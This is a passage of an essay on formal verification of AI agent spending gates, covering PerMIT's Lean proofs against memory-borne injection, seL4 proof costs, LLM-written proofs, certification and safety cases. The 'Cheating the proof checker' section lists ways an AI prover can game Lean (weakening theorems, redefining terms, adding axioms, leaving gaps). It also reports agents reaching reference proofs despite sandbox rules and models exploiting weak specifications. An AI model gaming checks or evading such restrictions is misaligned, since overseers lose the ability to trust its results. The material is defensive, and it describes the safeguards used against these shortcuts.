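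One theorem concerns actions and proves that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or that someone confirmed for that tool. The other proves a hyperproperty, because it compares two runs with the same user input and random choices but different untrusted memories. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaves identically, so hidden text can influence the agent only through what the gate displays. PerMIT achieves this by controlling what the agent can read, since no gate could establish it by monitoring a single run.

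Writing the proofs in Lean exposed three mistakes in the specification:

- **Identifiers.** When someone confirmed a stored item, marking the original as trusted would have shown the agent an identifier that the attacker could influence. PerMIT now makes a fresh copy with an identifier that doesn't depend on untrusted content.
- **Acknowledgements.** The agent would have received a message whenever text was pasted in, even if an attacker controlled the paste. The message now goes back to the source of the text.
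- **Overlapping cases.** One proof had treated "typed by the user" and "confirmed at the gate" as alternatives, although a value can be both.

The overlapping cases were only a flaw in the argument, but the mistakes about identifiers and acknowledgements would have made the two-run theorem false, because the agent could have behaved differently depending on something the gate never displayed. An ordinary test would probably have missed these mistakes, since they cause no crash or forbidden payment.

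Jiang and colleagues also list ten differences between the Lean model and the specification. Some make the theorem stronger, such as giving the attacker direct control of the component that searches untrusted memory. Others leave gaps that only proofs on paper cover. For example, if the agent abandons a tool call, PerMIT keeps any values that someone has already confirmed for that call, but the Lean model doesn't represent this. Lean also doesn't cover the part of PerMIT that shares memories between users, and no machine has checked that the model matches the specification. Readers can use a list like this to see where to test, which they couldn't learn from the words "machine-checked in Lean" alone.

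The corrected theorem about actions still permits combinations of values that a user might not want. A confirmation applies to one value and one tool, whatever the purpose, the date or the other values in the call. Suppose the user confirms a stranger's account number for a refund of 20 and separately types 5,000 when paying the rent. A payment of 5,000 to the stranger would combine a confirmed value with a typed one, so the theorem would allow it without another confirmation. "Trusted" also refers to where a value came from and who approved it, so a false statement can count as trusted.

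Lean found the faulty identifiers because they conflicted with a theorem that Jiang and colleagues had already decided to prove. It couldn't flag the refund example because that example conflicts with nothing they wrote down. Yin's derivation is similarly limited, since it is complete only for execution fidelity and the listed kinds of fault. Formalizing is a very good way to find requirements that contradict each other or don't support the stated conclusion, but it can't supply a requirement nobody thought of.

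### Judging whether a list of invariants is adequate

A single loss that occurs while every invariant holds shows that the list of invariants is incomplete. A team can use McLean's method to look for such cases before launch, by giving an outsider the invariants and asking for the worst system that satisfies them all. For the spending gate, the outsider might propose a system that pays the full 100 to the first merchant who asks, or one that refuses every payment. If the owner can't accept a proposed system, the list is missing a requirement.

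Two teams can also separately list the ways the agent could cause a serious loss, working from the owner's business rather than the gate's design. Suppose one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If its 15 are also 60% of all the ways, the total is 25. The teams found 23 between them, so they missed about two. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams are likely to overlook the same difficult cases.

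After launch, the team can leave the list of invariants unchanged for a fixed period and record whether each loss occurred because an invariant failed or while all of them held. Yin wrote the invariants after finding nine kinds of failure while building the system, so it is not surprising that they account for eight of the nine. The ninth, a failure to find any route for a transfer, left the money where it was. New failures would be a fairer test, but even if the next 30 losses all came from broken invariants, up to about 10% of future losses could still occur with every invariant intact, by the rule of three from the discussion of testing. The team also has to review the list whenever the agent gets a new tool. For example, an agent that can sign contracts can commit its owner to costs that never pass through the spending gate.

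## What proof costs and how much assurance the stakes justify

Even after a team has chosen the right invariants, proving them takes work, and each change to the system requires more. Opponents of compulsory formal models say few agent gates justify that effort. Much of their evidence comes from the seL4 operating-system kernel, because its developers kept unusually good records of how much work their proof took.

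### The price of seL4

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says the proof covers 7,500 of those lines and leaves out the start-up code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) puts the refinement proofs at about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of C. Supporting libraries and generated proofs bring the total to about 200,000 lines. The CompCert compiler, at about 6,000 lines, needed only 32,000 lines of proof.

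Estimates of the labour vary because they include different things.

| What the figure includes | Person-years |
|---|---|
| The whole project, including design, programming and research | About 25 |
| The proof, including new tools and libraries | About 20 |
| The proof work specific to seL4 | 11 or 12 |
| The team's estimate for proving a similar new kernel | 6 |

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, uses figures of 12 person-years and $350 per line of code. That comes to about $3 million. The paper accepts that the price may be justified for stable software that many other programs depend on, but calls it too high for most systems.

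As part of the proof, the team compared the C code with its detailed specification and found 144 defects in just under three person-years, or roughly one per person-week. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already revealed 16 others. Many of the 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, though some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. But the kernel had seen little use at that point, and a serious testing campaign might have found many of the same defects for less money.

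The effort it took to verify seL4 is a poor guide to the effort a small gate would need, because proof effort grows faster than the size of the statement being proved. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of research on large proofs, describes two studies of seL4. One found that effort is proportional to the length of a proof, and the other found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the statement's size, including the definitions it depends on. Together, these findings imply that proving a statement ten times as large takes about a hundred times the effort.

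They also imply that a team can greatly reduce the effort of proof by dividing a system into parts. If proving a statement of size *n* takes n² units of effort, proving *k* separate statements of size n/k takes k × (n/k)² = n²/k. Ten equal parts would take a tenth as much effort as the whole, plus the effort of proving that they fit together. This only works if each part has a simple interface. The operating system in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* has many small components for this reason, and seL4 keeps them apart.

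A spending gate with two numbers and three kinds of step is already a small part of this kind, and its proof takes half a page. seL4's $3 million cost is therefore a poor argument against requiring that proof, though it is a much better argument against requiring a proof of everything around the gate, such as its database and operating system.

### Paying again after each change

In their 1979 critique of program proofs, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that a sufficiently fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program, but only if the program stayed the same. The seL4 team has since measured how changes to a program affect the work of verifying it.

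| Change to seL4 | Work on the proof |
|---|---|
| Local optimisations that don't affect visible behaviour | Little, and roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new system call that combines existing ones, which took a day to build | Less than one person-week |
| A redesign of the scheduler, which decides what runs next | 9 person-months |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | About 1 person-year |
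| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

The single-use permissions affected less than 5% of the code, but an estimate based on lines of code would have been far too low. The kernel had to create and delete permissions in the middle of other operations, and many earlier proofs relied on this happening only under strict conditions. Some of the new conditions turned out to be false, so the team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

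Similarly, a seemingly small feature could require unexpected changes to the spending gate's proof. Raising the limit from 100 to 200 leaves the proof almost unchanged. But if the agent can receive refunds, each refund reduces the amount spent, and someone has to decide whether the agent may spend that money again. The team would need a new kind of step and perhaps a different invariant.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) reports that seL4's proofs had grown to well over a million lines. Anyone proving something new about the kernel therefore tries to disturb as few of them as possible. But old proofs can also reduce the work needed for new ones. The seL4 team took only 7.4 person-months to prove that programs can't modify data without permission, because it could work with the short abstract specification and rely on the existing refinement proof for the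 C code.

A small model takes much less work to maintain, as long as it stays small. Antahkarana's checker, for instance, repeats its search in seconds after each change.

### Proofs written by language models

All these figures come from people writing proofs by hand. Language models can now write many proofs themselves, as one did for Tether.

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, tested EasyProver, a system that runs a commercial model, Anthropic's Fable 5, with no extra training. One agent divides the problem and gives the pieces to others, which can divide them again. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents.

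EasyProver proved 588 of 600 statements from industrial software verification and showed that nine others were false. In an earlier study of the same 600 statements, general language models proved at most 1.67%. EasyProver also settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of small verified programs.

Because these tests had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues made a harder one. They had an AI agent write Rust programs for competitive programming problems, translated the programs into Lean, and asked another agent to write statements about them. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements and proved 1,054 of them (52.7%). The rate was 66.7% for programs that solve easy problems and 37.6% for programs that solve hard ones. The system found no refutations within the time limit, so the remaining statements could be false, or true but difficult to prove.

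One of the successes shows how much work a modest guarantee can take. A 67-line program sorts the values in even and odd positions separately. EasyProver's finished proof file has 336 lines and establishes that the program always finishes without an error and returns a list of the right length, but not that it sorts the values. EasyProver failed to prove that a 66-line merge sort always finishes without an error.

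The best dollar figures for the cost of proof are in Lwin (2026), *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*. Lwin gave coding agents 100 theorems to prove from existing verification projects, including compilers and type systems. Some agents worked alone, and others within a framework that reviews each proof. In the table, "strict" counts only proofs that also pass a demanding check on their assumptions.

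| Model and effort setting | Working alone | With the framework |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 93 solved, 82 strict, $69 | 100 solved, 88 strict, $62 |
| Claude Opus 5, very high | 100 solved, 89 strict, $135 | 100 solved, 96 strict, $111 |
| Claude Fable 5, low | 96 solved, 89 strict, $157 | 100 solved, 89 strict, $350 |

The dollar amounts cover all 100 tasks, so a proof cost between about $0.60 and $3.50. This is far cheaper than seL4, but the comparison favors the models because people had already written the definitions and chosen the theorems. The projects are also public, so the models may have seen some of the proofs during training. Lwin ran each configuration once and hasn't released the framework, which makes the results hard to check.

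A larger test suggests that length alone is no longer an obstacle. Using the framework, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a proof about a formal system used in proof assistants. The proof runs to roughly 28,600 lines, nearly as long as the proof of CompCert. A person gave the model strategic advice, and Lwin reports no standard cost for the proof.

Smaller models are still much weaker. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained open models to write verified programs in Dafny. Training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1% on a filtered set of tasks, but early results on tasks from a real cryptography library were poor.

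These experiments make it reasonable to expect that proving a gate as small as the spending gate will take little effort. They don't measure the work of maintaining a large proof through years of changes, where seL4's developers spent some of their greatest effort. A model may be good at repairing old proofs, since the proof assistant shows exactly which steps have stopped working, but somebody needs to test this on a long series of real changes.

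### Cheating the proof checker

An AI agent that can edit the files around a proof can replace the theorem the user wanted with an easier one, or assume the difficult part. Lean would accept either proof, because it checks only whether a proof is correct for the theorem and assumptions in the file. Both shortcuts have equivalents for the spending gate.

| Shortcut | Example for the spending gate | Safeguard in Lwin's framework |
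|---|---|---|
| Weaken the theorem | Add the assumption that requests never overlap | Freeze the statement and compare it with the original |
| Redefine a word in the theorem | Define "reachable" so that only the starting state counts | Reject new definitions that change what the theorem refers to |
| Assume the answer | Declare as an axiom that the gate never overspends | List every axiom the proof uses and allow only three standard ones |
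| Leave a gap | Insert Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof | Reject the placeholder, including in earlier results the proof uses |

Redefinition is the hardest to spot by eye, because the theorem looks the same. In Lwin's example, an agent could redefine "greatest element of a set" to mean any element, which would make a theorem about the greatest element much easier to prove.

When a proof passes these checks, a new AI session reviews it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The reviewer compiles the proof again and looks for unsupported assumptions and statements that hold vacuously. The framework uses a fingerprint of the file's contents to confirm that the reviewer and the checker examined the same file, and accepts the proof only if they did. For some tasks, a second, independently written program also checks the proof, so a fault in Lean's kernel is less likely to go unnoticed.

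The audits of software proofs found no axioms that the agents had introduced. The proofs that failed the strict check relied on earlier results in the same projects, and those results had gaps or required trust in compiled code. This matters to buyers because a supplier could build an honest proof on an earlier result that nobody finished.

Agents did find other people's answers. In some early runs they reached copies of the original proofs through the file system or the internet, even though their settings were supposed to prevent this. Lwin then blocked all network traffic except to the model provider. In an evaluation of another proving system, agents working on 26 of 86 audited tasks tried to contact public code-hosting sites, and the block refused all 425 requests. (A copied proof is still a valid proof, so this matters for measuring an agent's skill more than for trusting a gate.)

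The AI reviewer is the weakest safeguard because it belongs to the same model family as the agent that wrote the proof. The two may overlook the same things, as two programmers can when they work from the same specification. Ordinary programs freeze the statement and list the axioms, so those safeguards don't have this problem.

None of the safeguards can make up for a bad specification. In Tan's first experiment, the score on Dafny tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% during training, but Tan then discovered that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Similarly, a spending gate that never pays anything would pass every check in the table. As proofs get cheaper, the time people spend deciding what to prove will make up a larger share of the cost. This work can be slow even for experts. Tan mentions an advanced mathematics project in which a team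 needed a month to translate one theorem's statement into Lean.

### Where security experts rank formal verification

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society where effort would most improve AI security. Fourteen workshop participants scored the importance of each area, and another seven people judged how hard progress would be. Permission frameworks for AI agents ranked third in importance, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth.

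The reasons for including formal verification are similar to those for demanding proofs about gates. Agents may soon be too numerous and too fast for people to watch, and some may look for weaknesses in the systems that contain them. A proof can rule out a whole class of weaknesses. The suggested projects include a network that provably limits how much data an agent can send out, much as the spending gate limits money.

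Formal verification didn't make the separate list of the ten most cost-effective areas. The list ranks areas by comparing their importance with the effort required and how much other people are already doing. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that verified software has been extremely labour-intensive to produce, which probably explains much of the omission. They also expect AI coding agents to lower the cost, so the ranking could change quickly.

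The ranking summarizes a few informed opinions, and a difference of one or two places may mean nothing. Some of the authors also have a commercial interest in the results. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and standards for such attacks came second in cost-effectiveness. The authors disclosed this, and independent reviewers checked whether such interests had influenced the recommendations.

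### How certification schemes grade the demand

Governments and industries had to weigh the cost of safety evidence long before AI agents existed. They set several grades of evidence and required more where failure would do more harm.

The US Department of Defense did this for computer security in a 1985 standard, usually called the Orange Book. It has seven classes, D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1, from least to most demanding. Companion guidance tied the choice of class to the gap between the most secret data on a computer and the lowest clearance among its users. A low class was enough when every user was cleared to see all the data.

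At B1, developers may describe their security policy informally. B2 requires a formal model of the policy and a proof that the model is consistent with its axioms. A1 adds a formal specification of the design, which developers must show to be consistent with the model using both formal and informal methods. Even at A1, developers can argue informally that the code matches the specification, but they still have to test the code.

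The best-known model for this purpose was Bell and LaPadula's, but McLean's System Z satisfied its definition of security without protecting anything. So a scheme can require a formal model and still leave the evaluator to judge whether the model defines security correctly.

Buyers who required the highest class, A1, could also find that no product met it. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years developing a secure system for A1, then cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few customers.

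The Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced the Orange Book and several similar schemes, has seven assurance levels.

| Level | Official description | Formal model of the security policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | Not required |
| 2 | Structurally tested | Not required |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Not required |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Not required |
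| 5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Not required since version 3.1 (2006) |
| 6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Required |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | Required |

"Semiformal" means that developers use a notation with a fixed structure, such as a defined type of diagram, but without full mathematical definitions. Level 7 also requires formal descriptions of what the product does and of its overall design, with a proof that the two agree. The word "tested" still appears at every level, and level 7 requires more testing than level 6 because an independent evaluator must repeat all of the developer's tests, not just a sample. The proof has to cover the design but not the code, so seL4's proof goes further than level 7 in that respect.

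Certification can cost more than proof. In 2009 the seL4 team quoted an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for Common Criteria level 6 certification, nearly 30 times the $350 per line for seL4. A rule of thumb is weak evidence, and certification covers documents and inspections that a proof doesn't, but the gap suggests that a regulator could make a cheap proof expensive by requiring extensive paperwork.

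The DO-178C standard for aircraft software sets five levels according to what a failure could cause, from level E (no effect on safety) to level A (loss of the aircraft). It doesn't require a formal model, even at level A. A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They must justify that their method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. They must still test the software on the type of computer the aircraft will use, because analyzing the code can't show that it works with the hardware.

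Aircraft makers have used this freedom to save money. Airbus, for example, replaced some tests of individual functions in A380 software with proofs. This suggests that engineers will adopt proofs without being required to when proofs are cheaper than the tests they replace.

No widely accepted scheme of this kind exists yet for agent gates. The aviation levels would be a better starting point for one than the Orange Book's, because an agent's owner usually worries about what the agent might do as well as what it might read. A gate for office supplies and one for irreversible bank transfers could use the same code and still belong at different levels.

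### Assurance cases

Certification schemes combine several kinds of evidence but don't always explain how that evidence supports the final claim. An assurance case is a structured argument that shows this connection. It divides a claim about a system into smaller claims and gives evidence for each one, along with the assumptions the argument depends on. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades.

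For the spending gate, the main claim might be that no more than 100 leaves the account. The smaller claims would cover the rules in the model and the conditions under which a proof about those rules also applies to the running system. Proofs, tests and bank records would each support some of the smaller claims, and the main claim follows only if all of them are true.

This structure shows where more evidence would help most. Suppose the team estimates how likely each part is to be wrong:

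| Claim | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The rules in the model keep spending within 100 | 0.1% |
| The code follows the model | 2% |
| The payment company pays at most once per approval | 1% |
| Money has no other way out | 5% |

The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum, 8.1%, whether or not the errors are related. A perfect proof about the model would lower this bound only to 8.0%, while reducing the doubt about other ways out to 1% would lower it to 4.1%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses, but a team with roughly these doubts should check the account's passwords before it improves the proof. If the team had no proof and put its doubt about the rules at 10%, it should start with the proof.

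In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training the most capable AI models. Such a case might claim that no agent in a training run can act on outside systems, and support the claim with a proof about the network's rules, attacks by an outside team, and records of earlier runs. It would also have to state the assumption that the filter on internet addresses covers every route out, which failed in OpenAI's own training run that month. A written case can't prevent such a failure, but it gives reviewers a specific assumption to challenge before the run starts.

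Critics object that people can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the Nimrod's recent safety case had missed the danger because the people responsible assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist, has said that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

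The danger is greater for a company that has already paid for the computers and promised investors a new model. A proof doesn't remove it, because the company can prove a convenient property and leave out an awkward one.

Supporters reply that the company would make the decision anyway, and that without a written case outsiders couldn't find the weak point in its reasoning. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study assurance cases, want authors to search for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each.

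This reply is convincing only if the case can lead to a refusal. A company can make that more likely by publishing the conditions for stopping before it has any results, and by giving an outside team the time and access to argue that the run is unsafe. The clearest sign that the system works would be failed cases that led the company to change or cancel projects. If every case succeeds, an outsider can't easily tell whether the engineering is good or the cases are just well written.

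### Working out when a proof is worth requiring

A regulator or buyer can compare the cost of a proof with the losses it is likely to prevent. Let *q* be the chance that a gate has a serious fault that its tests missed and a proof would reveal, and let *L* be the loss that the fault would cause. If the first proof costs *C* and each of *n* later changes costs *R* to prove again, the proof pays for itself when

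q × L > C + n × R.

Suppose the first proof costs $2,000, mostly for people to write and check the statement, and each of 20 later changes costs $200, for a total of $6,000. If one gate in a hundred has a fault that the proof would catch, a proof is worth requiring when the loss from that fault would exceed $600,000. If the proof cost about $3 million, as seL4's did, the loss would have to exceed $300 million, even without later changes. When a failure could kill people, a regulator may prefer to set a maximum acceptable risk, as in aviation, but it still needs to know how often gates have such faults to judge whether proofs would help to meet that limit.

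Researchers could now measure *q* directly. They could collect 300 gates that their developers consider ready for use, write the most important invariant for each, and have AI provers try to prove it or find a counterexample. A person would then check whether each counterexample causes an actual loss in the running software. If 30 gates had serious faults, *q* would be about 10%, and a $6,000 proof would be worth requiring for any gate that could lose more than $60,000. If none did, *q* would probably be below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, and the proof would be worth requiring only for much larger losses.

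The same researchers could follow the gates through a year of updates and record what each new proof cost.
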